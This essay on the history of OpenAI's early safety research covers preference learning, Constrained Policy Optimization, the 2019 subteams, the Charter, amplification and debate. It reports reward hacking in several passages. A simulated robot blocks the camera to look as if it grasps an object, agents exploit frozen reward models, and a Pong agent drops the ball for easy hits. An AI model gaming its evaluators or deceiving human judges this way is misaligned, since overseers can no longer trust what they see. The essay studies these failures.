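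With the plain formula, a single careless answer can produce a large loss. If the two sums differ by 10, the predicted probability that the person will choose the clip with the higher sum is almost 1, and choosing the other clip by mistake produces a loss of about 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right answer is. The predicted probability becomes 0.9P + 0.05, which never falls below 0.05, so no single answer can produce a loss above 3. In the example with sums of 2 and 1, the probability drops only from 0.73 to 0.71.

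Christiano and colleagues also train an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, and average the results. They use the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show people. The program draws ten times as many pairs as it needs, has each model predict the person's answer, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. A person's answer would probably teach them more if the models gave the first clip chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of being preferred than if all three gave it 0.9. They call this method crude, and on some tasks it produced a worse agent than choosing pairs at random did.

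### Simulated robots and Atari games

Most of the tests used tasks that already had a reward function. The researchers hid it from the agents trained on human answers and used it to measure their performance. For comparison, they trained other agents on the true reward, and others on synthetic answers from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

The eight robot tasks ran in the MuJoCo physics simulator and included balancing a pole, reaching for a dot and running on two or four legs. With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons they did slightly better, perhaps because the learned reward also rewarded behavior that usually comes just before success. Human answers ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful, depending on the task. On the four-legged "Ant", however, human answers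 did better, apparently because the contractors had instructions to prefer a robot standing upright.

Each task had only one run with human answers, and one author supplied the answers for two of the eight tasks. The researchers also removed a penalty for using too much force in the joints, because a person watching a video cannot see force. That made the comparison fairer, but the same limit means the method cannot teach an agent to avoid harm that doesn't show up on screen.

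For each of seven Atari games, contractors compared 5,500 pairs of clips while the agent played for 50 million steps. The clips covered at most 275,000 of those steps, or about half a percent. The researchers blacked out the score so that the reward model could not read it.

Results varied considerably by game. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic comparisons were enough to match or nearly match training on the true score. In Breakout and Space Invaders, the agents improved but never reached that level. Agents trained on human answers usually did about as well as those trained on synthetic ones, or slightly worse. In Q\*bert, they never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to follow. In Enduro, a racing game in which the player has to overtake other cars, training on human answers worked better than training on the true score. An agent that explores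 at random rarely overtakes another car and so rarely scores, but the contractors also rewarded it for getting closer to the car in front.

Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, called the Enduro result superhuman but said that the system had "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, such as Q\*bert and Breakout. They also thought it would have to learn from fewer comparisons before anyone could use it on real problems. The paper, however, concluded that further savings in human time would soon stop mattering much. Contractors took three to five seconds over each answer, and 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari run cost about $25.

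The researchers then taught agents behaviors for which no reward function existed. The best known is a backflip by the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Teaching it took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of one person's time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the agent itself practiced for about 70 hours of simulated time. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. Their formula included the speed of backward rotation multiplied by a factor that grew with height. This reward also produced a backflip, but a much less elegant one. Other agents learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and to keep level with the other cars in Enduro from about 1,300.

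The researchers gave the feedback for these new behaviors themselves and judged the results by eye. The demonstrations are still more relevant to alignment than the benchmark scores, because the benchmark tasks already had reward functions and there was no need to learn them. Alex Ray, who later worked on safe exploration, wrote the OpenAI announcement with Amodei and Christiano. That summer OpenAI also released RL-Teacher, a version of the system in under 1,000 lines of Python (excluding the agents), with a web page for giving feedback.

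### Adding demonstrations

OpenAI and DeepMind continued the work together in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which addressed two weaknesses of the 2017 method. An agent that explores at random may never do anything worth comparing, and a person who picks between clips conveys only a few hundred bits of information an hour. Four of the six authors, including Leike and Legg, were at DeepMind, and the other two, Amodei and Geoffrey Irving, were at OpenAI.

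In the version by Ibarz and colleagues, an expert first plays a few rounds of the game, and the agent learns to imitate them. People or a program then compare clips, as before, and the agent improves on its imitation by training on the learned reward. They tried this on nine games with up to 6,800 comparisons each, mostly synthetic. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring, the agent made no progress when it had comparisons but no demonstrations.

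The table gives average scores for the human expert, for an agent trained on demonstrations and synthetic comparisons, and for an agent trained on demonstrations and the true score.

| Game | Human expert | Learned reward | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
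| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues describe the agent as superhuman in Pong and Enduro, although the human they compared it with lost at Pong on average. Agents trained on the learned reward did worse than agents trained on the true score in seven of the nine games, but the latter had far more information because they saw the score at every step.

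An agent's score is also a poor measure of its reward model, because the score depends so much on the RL algorithm. Ibarz and colleagues used a different algorithm from the 2017 team. Without demonstrations, their agent scored 1,600 in Enduro, where the 2017 agent had scored 0 with synthetic answers, but 3,000 in Beamrider, where the 2017 agent had scored 10,000. They also dropped the ensemble, because choosing questions by disagreement worked no better than choosing at random and slowed training.

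### When the reward model is wrong

The learned reward is only as good as the judgment of the people who supply the answers. In one OpenAI experiment, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, which solved that particular problem.

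People preferred clips that looked like grasping, and the robot could produce them by blocking the view, without any notion of deceiving anyone. *Concrete Problems* describes a similar robot that closes its own eyes to avoid seeing a mess, but here the robot blocked the human judge's view. The fix depended on somebody noticing the trick. Amodei mentioned the danger of AI systems tricking people when he talked to Wiblin, and he described the whole method as "one little bit of progress" on one safety problem.

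A reward model can also go wrong even when people answer perfectly. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The comparisons came from early, clumsy play, so the reward model's predictions were poor for the skilled play that came later.

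Ibarz and colleagues tested this more directly. They took the reward model from their most successful run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Starting with a finished reward model did not significantly improve performance in any game, and the new agent did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted reward kept rising while the true score collapsed, because the agent had found behavior that the model rewarded too highly. When people kept answering during training, they could mark such behavior as bad once it became common. Ibarz and colleagues found no lasting reward hacking in that case, though the true score sometimes dropped temporarily, especially when the answers contained many errors.

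Some of the human judges were trying to help but gave feedback that led to unwanted behavior. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judge penalized the character's deaths, which the game's scoring does not, and the agent became passive, as safe RL researchers would expect from too large a penalty. In Pong and Breakout, the judge cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop because the restart gave it an easy hit.

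### No limits during training

Preference learning and safe RL both rely on people to supply knowledge that the agent lacks. Ray and colleagues later listed acting in line with human preferences as one of several definitions of safety in RL. The two approaches also shared an algorithm, trust region policy optimization, which Schulman and Abbeel had helped to develop. Christiano and colleagues used it to train their simulated robots, and Achiam and colleagues built their method for constrained RL on it.

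But the 2017 method puts no limit on what the agent does while it learns. A real warehouse robot trained this way would begin by moving at random, and a contractor could mark a collision as bad only after it had happened and appeared in a clip. The contractor would see less than 1% of the robot's behavior, and only after a delay. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments with human judges, people labelled clips about every six hours, and the agent took roughly 1.2 million steps in between.

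The method also combines danger and progress in a single reward, whereas a CMDP keeps a separate cost with its own limit. A comparison shows which of two clips is better but not by how much. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a choice between rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same answer as a choice between 10 and 100. Similarly, preferring an unbroken vase to a broken one produces the same answer as preferring an unhurt colleague to an injured one. To learn that the injury is far worse, the reward model needs other comparisons that link the injury to the broken vase. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent never learned to come up for air, partly because the reward from extra time shooting enemies outweighed the small penalty for the end of a game.

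Human feedback can also constrain what an agent does. In *Trial without Error*, published in July, a month after the preference paper, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person spend four hours watching an agent learn Atari games and blocking any action that would lead to a catastrophe. A second network learned to imitate the person's decisions, which reduced the human labor. When the catastrophes were simple to recognize, the scheme prevented all of them without affecting the agent's learning. An ordinary RL agent failed to avoid them because its network lost what it had learned about the danger as training went on. Saunders and colleagues calculated that the scheme would need too much human labor to be feasible in more complicated environments.

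Owain Evans, a co-author, worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and had read a draft of the preference paper. So at least one researcher from the side of the field that worried about superintelligence was already working on safe exploration.

The DeepMind side of the collaboration soon described this gap in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). The paper proposed learned reward functions as a general approach to alignment and listed "unacceptable outcomes" among the main difficulties. Its examples include a cooking robot that uses poisonous ingredients and emails that a personal assistant should never write. Leike and colleagues wrote that an agent has to learn about unsafe states without visiting them, and included constraints among the possible remedies.

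Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, again including Leike and Legg, found one way to do that in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019). Their program uses a learned model of the environment to generate hypothetical behavior, which a person labels with rewards before the agent acts in the real environment. The reward model learned to detect unsafe states, and the person could correct reward hacking before deployment. However, the model of the environment must be trained on data that some other policy has already collected, so somebody must first have explored the environment without doing too much damage.

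## 2017: Constrained Policy Optimization and its lead author's move to OpenAI

In May 2017, a month before OpenAI and DeepMind published the preference experiments, Achiam and three colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, released Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). CPO trains a neural network to solve a constrained MDP. It is designed to keep the expected cost within the limit after every update, so that the agent behaves acceptably during training as well as at the end. The preference experiments put no limit on what an agent did while it learned. Achiam and his colleagues presented CPO that August at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Sydney.

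CPO is better counted as Berkeley's work than as that of OpenAI's safety team, although its first author, Joshua Achiam, soon joined the team. It lists Berkeley as the only affiliation for Achiam, David Held and Aviv Tamar. Pieter Abbeel listed both Berkeley and OpenAI, where he was a research scientist in 2016 and 2017, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People*.

Achiam's personal website, *Just Josh*, lists bachelor's degrees in physics and aerospace engineering from the University of Florida. Abbeel and Shankar Sastry supervised his doctorate at Berkeley. His thesis includes a 2016 project with Sastry on how to keep an agent exploring when rewards are rare. They gave the agent extra reward for reaching states that its model of the environment had failed to predict. This encourages the agent to seek out the unfamiliar, the tendency that safe exploration has to restrain.

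In May 2026, Achiam testified about his arrival at OpenAI in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, report that he started as an intern in the summer of 2017, became a full-time employee in December and worked on safety research. Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site, reports that the internship began in September. On either date, he arrived after the release of CPO and around the time Amodei described a safety team of two.

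Achiam testified that OpenAI then had about 50 people, most of them doctoral students or recent graduates, and felt like an extension of a university laboratory. He continued his doctorate after the move and finished it in 2021. In his thesis acknowledgements, he thanks Amodei for challenging him to discard broken ideas and accept what experiments showed. That advice applied to CPO in 2019, when it did badly on the team's own benchmark.

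### Predicting the cost of a policy nobody has tried

Altman's linear programming method requires a known model and a finite number of states. It therefore doesn't work for a simulated humanoid whose state has 102 continuous variables and whose physics the algorithm has to learn by trial and error.

Researchers had already proposed several ways to handle constraints in such problems. Lagrangian methods, which Achiam and colleagues call primal-dual optimization, can produce a safe policy by the end of training, but they don't guarantee that earlier policies are safe. A robot learning on a factory floor would run those earlier policies near people. A 2007 method by Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya corrects the direction of each update once a policy has reached the constraint limit, but it can't prevent the policy from becoming unsafe. For self-driving cars, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and two co-authors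 had avoided the problem by letting a neural network choose what the car should try to do and leaving safety to a trajectory planner that did not learn.

Keeping every policy safe requires knowing the cost of a new policy before adopting it. Running the new policy would measure that cost directly, but may be dangerous. CPO therefore estimates the cost from data that the robot collected under its current policy, and the theory behind CPO concerns how wrong that estimate can be.

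The estimate uses a quantity called the advantage. Suppose the warehouse robot is at a junction, where its current policy π leads on average to a future cost of 1. If it turns left and then goes back to following π, the future cost averages 3. Turning left then has a cost advantage of 2 (the word comes from rewards, where a higher number is better). An exact formula connects the advantages to the total cost of any new policy π′:

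J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × the average cost advantage, under π, of the actions π′ takes in the states π′ visits

The factor 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, is roughly the number of steps that matter, because later costs count for less. When γ is 0.99, the factor is 100. So if the new policy's actions have an average cost advantage of 0.02, the total cost rises by 2.

The formula requires the states that the new policy will visit, but the robot has data only on the states that the old policy visited, so CPO uses those instead. This makes almost no difference when the change in policy is very small, but it can matter a lot when the change is larger. For example, a robot that turns left more often will spend more time in the left-hand aisle, where it may have little experience.

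### A bound on the error

To bound the error, Achiam and colleagues measure how much the two policies differ. In each state, they take half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the policies give to each action. If the old policy turns left 20% of the time and the new one 30%, the difference is ½(0.1 + 0.1), or 0.1. This measure, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies that never choose the same action. D is its average over the states that the old policy visits.

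They then prove that the new policy's cost is at most:

J_C(π) + [estimated change in cost] + 2γεD/(1 − γ)²

CPO calculates the estimated change from the old states. The estimate can be too low by at most the last term. In that term, ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in each state. A similar formula with the sign of the last term reversed gives a lower limit on the new policy's reward.

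The proof has two main steps. First, the states that the two policies visit can differ by at most γD/(1 − γ), on the same scale from 0 to 1. Small differences between actions can add up, since one different turn leads to a different aisle, where every later action may differ too. Second, each unit of difference in the states can change the total cost by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). Multiplying these two bounds gives the last term.

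This result was also useful for ordinary RL. John Schulman, Abbeel and three co-authors had introduced trust region policy optimization (TRPO) in 2015. Large updates can ruin a neural network policy, so TRPO looks for the best new policy within a small "trust region" around the current one. Their theory used the largest difference between the two policies in any state, but the practical algorithm limited only the average difference. The bound by Achiam and colleagues uses the average, so it helped explain why TRPO worked in practice. Peter Chen independently derived an equivalent bound at about the same time.

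### The update

TRPO measures the difference between policies by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, another standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. At each update it chooses the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose average KL divergence from the current policy is at most δ. CPO adds one condition for each cost:

maximize the estimated reward of π′, subject to
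J_C(π) + [estimated change in cost] ≤ d
average KL divergence between π′ and π ≤ δ

Achiam and colleagues had a stricter version that subtracts the error term from the estimated reward and adds it to the estimated cost. With this version, the reward never falls and the cost never exceeds its limit, as long as the first policy is within the limit. They did not use it because when γ is close to 1, the error term is so large that the algorithm can take only tiny steps. CPO takes larger steps but gives up the strict guarantee.

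In its place, they prove a limit on how far over the line a single update can go. A known inequality says that the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so D is at most √(δ/2). Putting this into the error term gives a worst-case cost of:

d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)²

If δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, then √(2δ) is about 0.141 and (1 − γ)² is 0.0001, so the guarantee allows the new policy's expected cost to exceed the limit by about 1,400. If the robot can incur a cost of at most 1 per step, its discounted total can't exceed 100, so the allowed excess is about fourteen times the highest possible total.

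This happens in two steps of the proof. With δ = 0.01, the policies differ by at most 0.07 on average. The first step multiplies 0.07 by γ/(1 − γ), which is 99, to give a bound of 7 on the difference between the states they visit, although even two policies that visit no states in common differ by only 1. The second step multiplies the 7 by 200. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which makes the excess about 5,600 times ε. Their limits were between 0.1 and 10.

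A smaller ε would help, and ε does shrink as the new policy gets closer to the old one. To keep the excess to 1 in the example, ε would have to be about 0.0007. But ε is the worst value over all states, including ones the robot has never visited, so nobody can measure it from the robot's data. Reducing δ would shrink the excess only slowly, because the excess depends on the square root of δ. With ε fixed at 1, an excess of 1 would require a δ of about 5 billionths, two million times smaller than the one they used.

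In the abstract, Achiam and colleagues promise "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". With ordinary settings, the theorem doesn't support the word "near", so the evidence for it has to come from the experiments. The theorem does show that large steps, a long horizon and actions with very uneven costs make a violation worse. It also applies to any kind of policy, including a neural network, and Achiam and colleagues knew of no earlier policy search method for CMDPs that combined this generality with a guarantee about the policies during training. The bound on the error in CPO's predicted cost was far too loose to certify a robot, but an engineer could still reasonably value CPO for checking that prediction before every update.

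### From the theorem to a program

The CPO update is still too hard to solve exactly for a network with thousands of weights, so the program approximates it. It treats reward and cost as linear in the weights, which is nearly true for small steps, and treats the trust region as an ellipsoid. The problem is then to find the best step inside the ellipsoid that stays on the side of a flat boundary that the cost limit allows. With one cost limit, this requires finding only two numbers, however many weights the network has, and Achiam and colleagues derive a formula for them.

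To see what the update does, suppose a network has only two weights. Increasing the first by 1 adds 4 to the reward and 1 to the cost, while increasing the second by 1 adds 3 to the reward and nothing to the cost. A step can have a length of at most 1. The best step depends on how close the current cost is to the limit.

| Cost before the step | Step (first weight, second weight) | Change in reward | Cost after the step | Implied penalty per unit of cost |
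|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 below the limit | (0.8, 0.6) | +5 | 1.2 below | 0 |
| 0.6 below | (0.6, 0.8) | +4.8 | at the limit | 1.75 |
| At the limit | (0, 1) | +3 | at the limit | 4 |
| 0.5 above | (−0.5, 0.87) | +0.6 | at the limit | 5.7 |
| 2 above | (−1, 0) | −4 | 1 above | none (recovery step) |

Far below the limit, the cost has no effect on the step, and CPO behaves exactly like TRPO. As the cost approaches the limit, the step turns away from the weight that raises it. In the last row, no permitted step can bring the cost back to the limit at once, so CPO takes the step that reduces the cost fastest, regardless of the reward. Achiam and colleagues call this a recovery step. It is necessary because estimation errors can produce a policy that breaks the limit.

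The last column shows the main difference between CPO and a Lagrangian method. CPO computes the penalty from scratch at every update, so the penalty can go from 0 to 4 in one step. The Lagrangian method in the paper starts from the previous penalty and adds the learning rate times the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit. With the learning rate of 0.01 used in the experiments and a cost that stayed 10 above the limit, the penalty would take 40 updates to rise from 0 to 4, and the robot would break the limit during all of them.

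Before taking a step, the program checks it against estimates from its latest data, without the straight-line approximation. If the step would break the limit or leave the trust region, the program shortens it and checks again.

Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin, called cost shaping. In their experiments, the robot incurs a cost of 1 whenever it is in an unsafe state. A second neural network learns to predict the probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps (20 in most tasks), and the program adds this probability to the cost. The total therefore starts to rise before the robot reaches an unsafe state, and it is never lower than the true cost. The margin is least reliable early in training because the second network learns from examples of the robot entering unsafe states.

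### Running in circles and gathering apples

The experiments used two tasks and three simulated robots: a point that moves around a plane, a four-legged "ant" with 8 controls, and a simple humanoid with 10.

In Circle, the robot earns reward for running fast around a large circle, but only a narrow strip through the middle of the circle is safe. For the ant, the circle has a radius of 10 and the strip extends 3 units to either side of the center. No walls mark the edges of the strip, so the robot can detect them only through the cost. The best safe policy is to run along the two edges, where the direction of travel roughly matches the circle's.

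In Gather, the robot receives a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and a cost of 1 for each bomb. Each run starts with two apples and eight bombs on the map for the point robot, and eight of each for the ant. The ant also loses 10 reward if it falls over, which ends the run.

| Task | Cost limit | Steps per run | Steps of data per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Circle | 5 | 50–65 | 50,000 |
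| Ant, Circle | 10 | 500 | 100,000 |
| Humanoid, Circle | 10 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Point, Gather | 0.1 | 15 | 50,000 |
| Ant, Gather | 0.2 | 500 | 100,000 |

In the point robot's version of Gather, a limit of 0.1 lets the robot hit about one bomb in every ten runs. Achiam and colleagues trained each algorithm five times on the point robot's tasks and ten times on the others, and plotted the averages.

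They first trained the robots with TRPO, which ignores the cost. Those policies broke the limits, which confirmed that maximizing reward alone would not keep the robots safe. CPO brought the cost close to its limit in all five tasks and kept it there. With the point robot, the cost followed the limit almost exactly.

To make the comparison fair, Achiam and colleagues gave the Lagrangian method the same trust region steps as CPO and used the better of two learning rates. It usually ended with a policy within the limit, but during training it often let the cost go too high or pushed it too low. The clearest failure was with the ant in the Circle task. For about 350 updates, or 35 million steps, the ant stayed roughly within the limit, mainly because it could hardly run. Then it learned to run, and the cost rose sharply before the penalty could increase enough to control it.

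One remedy is to start with a very high penalty and let it come down. Achiam and colleagues tried a starting penalty of 1,000 with the point robot. This kept the robot within the limit but could greatly reduce the reward. They also doubted that it would work in general, because the penalty might already have come down by the time a robot learned a dangerous new behavior, as it would have for an ant robot that learned to run only late in training.

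Fixed penalties did worse. In the ant's version of Circle, an ant trained with a penalty of 1 per unit of cost pursued reward and incurred an enormous cost. With a penalty of 5, the ant avoided the cost but never learned to earn any reward. The warehouse robot in the earlier example switches between these extremes at a penalty of 0.8, and the ant evidently does so somewhere between 1 and 5. An engineer could find the right value only by training the ant again with other penalties.

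These results are good evidence that CPO could control the cost of a neural network policy in simulation, and that a penalty recalculated at every step reacts faster than one that accumulates. They are weaker evidence that CPO is the better algorithm in general, because there were only five tasks, each with a single constraint, and the researchers had designed them for the paper. The comparison also relied on judging by eye which curves had fewer spikes. In all but one task, the curves showed the shaped cost, which includes the safety margin, because the algorithms were controlling that cost. When Achiam and colleagues measured the true cost for the ant, CPO came close to satisfying the limit without the margin and did better with it.

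The method also depended on a setting that they found by trial and error. It controls how much the program judges an action by the costs observed later in a run, rather than by a learned prediction of them. With the most obvious value, the program greatly overestimated how sharply the ant's and the humanoid's costs would change, so it took unsafe steps. Another value fixed this. In a simulator, this kind of search uses only computing time, but a robot on a factory floor would have taken the unsafe steps in the real world.

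In the thesis version of the paper, Achiam claims only that CPO enforces constraints better in "these experiments", and he adds that "the story is complicated". By then the team's 2019 benchmark had reversed the ranking of the two methods on harder tasks.

### How the paper justifies the work

Achiam and colleagues give two reasons for using constraints. The first is that for many tasks it is easier to write down a reward and some limits than to get the right behavior from a reward alone. The second is physical safety. They write in the abstract that "systems that physically interact with or around humans should satisfy safety constraints", give the example in the introduction of a factory arm that might hurt people working nearby, and describe CPO in the conclusion as a step towards using RL in the real world.

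The paper and its appendix do not mention AGI, superintelligence, alignment or human extinction. The closest phrase is "rare but catastrophic events", in a description of another group's method for making agents avoid such events. The paper cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* once, for safe exploration, but this is little evidence of anyone's view of extinction, because *Concrete Problems* itself distanced itself from discussion of superintelligence.

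Conference papers on robot control don't normally mention this concern, but Christiano and colleagues cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in one published the same year, which was also about training simulated robots and written for machine learning researchers. If any of the four at Berkeley had wanted to connect their work to the concern, they could have done so with a single reference. The lack of one slightly favors the simpler reading, that they wrote the paper because they wanted robots to learn without hurting anyone, though we can't tell from it what Achiam believed privately in the spring of 2017.

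The funding was also tied to industry and computer security. The Team for Research in Ubiquitous Secure Technology, which received money from the US National Science Foundation, supported Achiam. The project also had support from Berkeley Deep Drive, a university program on AI for vehicles, and from Siemens, whose researchers had studied safe exploration on a simulated gas turbine nine years earlier. None of these funders was known for an interest in existential risk, unlike the Future of Life Institute, which had supported Christiano's work on *Concrete Problems*.

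By December, Achiam had taken a full-time job in safety research at a laboratory trying to build AGI. He evidently thought safety was worth working on there, but he could have taken the job to continue his work on safe exploration, with colleagues who had money, computers and an interest in the subject. His thesis reprints the CPO paper with small changes, preceded by a new chapter that discusses AGI and alignment by name.

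## 2018 to 2019: four subteams, and work on amplification, debate and language models

By April 2019, OpenAI's safety team had grown from two people into four subteams. Geoffrey Irving briefly defined each one in his talk slides, *Safety at OpenAI* (Irving, 2019). He had helped run the Atari experiments that combined human comparisons with demonstrations.

| Subteam | Subject |
|---|---|
| Reflection | Learning what people want by asking them questions |
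| Clarity | Interpreting what goes on inside neural networks |
| Robustness | What happens if the training objective is already right |
| Foresight | How neural networks change as they get bigger |

The Robustness subteam worked on safe exploration, asking whether disasters would happen during training. It also studied adversarial examples (inputs that make a network behave badly) and how to know whether a system has met its objective.

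*Concrete Problems* had already distinguished choosing the wrong objective from learning badly with the right one. The subteams' work divided in the same way. Constrained RL takes the reward and cost functions as given, whereas the Reflection subteam tried to find out what people would want such functions to contain.

The two traditions therefore shared a team by dividing the work, which didn't require anyone to change their mind about why safety mattered. People in Robustness could assume that the objective was right, and people in Reflection could leave accidents during training to others. When Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate in 2018, they wrote that debate was not designed to solve robustness problems and would need other methods alongside it.

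The author lists are consistent with this. Amodei coauthored the team's papers on human preferences, amplification, debate and language models, and also Safety Gym, its 2019 benchmark for safe exploration. Ray and Achiam, his coauthors on Safety Gym, did not coauthor any of those other papers. But author lists leave out a lot of everyday contact, such as Ray's help in writing the announcement of the 2017 preference method.

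The division was also less clear than it looks, because a cost limit expresses something people want, and somebody has to decide what counts as a cost.

The other two subteams' work overlapped with that of people who later founded Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, several of them worked out in 2019 how predictably AI systems improve with more computation, which was Foresight's subject. Chris Olah led OpenAI's research on interpreting neural networks before he co-founded Anthropic. *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* reports that most of that research stopped at OpenAI after the Anthropic split.

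### The Charter and a course for newcomers

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018. The "Long-term safety" section commits the whole company to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to encouraging other AI researchers to adopt that research. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

In the same passage, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that leaves no time for precautions. If another safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI also expected safety and security concerns to make it publish less of its research in future.

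The Charter pledges to avoid uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power", but it does not mention extinction. It also commits OpenAI to staying at the forefront of AI capabilities, on the grounds that safety and policy work alone would not give it enough influence. The principles that OpenAI published in April 2026 leave out the promise to step aside, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

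Seven months after the Charter, OpenAI released *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, a free online course. Achiam was its main developer, according to its author's note. The course has an introduction to the theory, an essay on becoming an RL researcher, a reading list, exercises and short programs for six algorithms, including TRPO, on which Achiam had built CPO.

According to the introduction to OpenAI's *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, people often asked the company how to start contributing to AI safety. OpenAI advised them all to study deep learning and deep RL. It expected deep learning, and deep RL in particular, to be central to powerful AI, so safety methods would have to work with them. The introduction also says that OpenAI needed people to help make AGI safe and that the necessary skills were scarce. OpenAI's announcement of the course linked it to a line in the Charter about a global community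 working on "AGI's global challenges".

Eighteen months earlier, Achiam and his coauthors had justified CPO without mentioning AGI. The new course shows that he was willing to present RL as preparation for work on AGI safety. The course is weaker evidence of his own fears, because its introduction gives OpenAI's view and follows the company's stated mission.

The course also brought the two traditions together at a workshop at OpenAI on 2 February 2019, which about 90 people attended and nearly 300 more watched online. Achiam taught the foundations of RL, according to his review of the day, OpenAI's *Spinning Up in Deep RL* (2019). Amodei then told the audience that the central problem in AI safety was correctly specifying what an agent should do, and that mistakes could be dangerous if the agent was very powerful.

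### Amplification

The 2017 preference method relies on people recognizing good behavior. Irving warned in his slides that direct human feedback "might break for AGI", because people might be unable to judge the behavior of a system more capable than they are.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. The results take about ten years to appear, so an engineer would be tempted to train an agent on something quicker to measure, such as how satisfied people say they are. But an agent that maximizes reported satisfaction may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings. The paper cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the concern that such mismatches between the measure and the real goal could make powerful AI systems dangerous.

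Their method, iterated amplification, has the agent help the person who is training it. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation, and the choice is between Alaska and Bali. Four processes run at the same time:

1. A person splits the question into subquestions, such as what each trip would cost and what the weather would be like. Copies of the agent answer them, and the person combines their answers into a decision.
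2. A second network learns to imitate the person, both in choosing subquestions and in combining the answers.
3. The imitator works through many more questions with the agent's help, which saves the person's time.
4. The agent trains on the finished questions and answers, so that it learns to give in one step an answer that took several copies of it to work out.

At first the agent answers at random, so the person can reliably answer only questions simple enough to need no help. The agent learns those answers, and the person can then handle slightly harder questions by splitting them into ones the agent has learned. The agent learns the new answers too, and the process repeats. If every question splits into three, then after ten rounds the agent gives answers that would take 3¹⁰, or 59,049, simple questions to work out from scratch. The agent doesn't have to go through those questions itself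 and may reach the answer in a quite different way.

When combining the answers, the person decides how much a warm beach is worth compared with a cheaper flight. The agent is supposed to learn such value judgments along with the facts, without anyone writing a reward function.

Christiano and his coauthors tested the method on five mathematical tasks, with a program taking the person's place.

| Task | Question | How the program split it | Times the program was needed |
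|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Where does an item end up after up to 63 identical shuffles? | Two runs of half as many shuffles | 7,000 |
| Expression | What is the value of a variable defined by other variables? | Find the values of the other variables | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
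| Shortest path | How many steps apart are two points in a network? | Find the first step and ask how far remains | 24,000 |
| Union find | What label belongs to the group that contains a given point? | Find a point on the way to the label and ask about that | 20,000 |

The agent learned all five tasks in nearly as few training steps as one trained on the correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification called the program at most 24,000 times per task, because learning to split a question is much easier than learning to answer it.

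The experiments showed that training could stay stable even though the agent learned from its own earlier answers, which might be expected to make errors accumulate. For example, if an agent is right 99% of the time and the next question depends on two of its answers, the combined answer will be right only about 98% of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

However, each of these tasks can be split up by an exact procedure. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results provide no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real questions. They thought it likely, because organizations often outperform individuals, and copies of an agent would have no internal politics. Splitting a question also doesn't have to be efficient, because the agent can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10% better than one. But people in an organization usually share years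 of background knowledge, while an agent that sees only its own subquestion may miss why it matters.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a related method, which the three found while trying to understand amplification better. Two AI agents each answer a question. They then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them said the most true and useful things. One agent's win is the other's loss, and both learn by playing against each other, much as earlier systems had learned Go.

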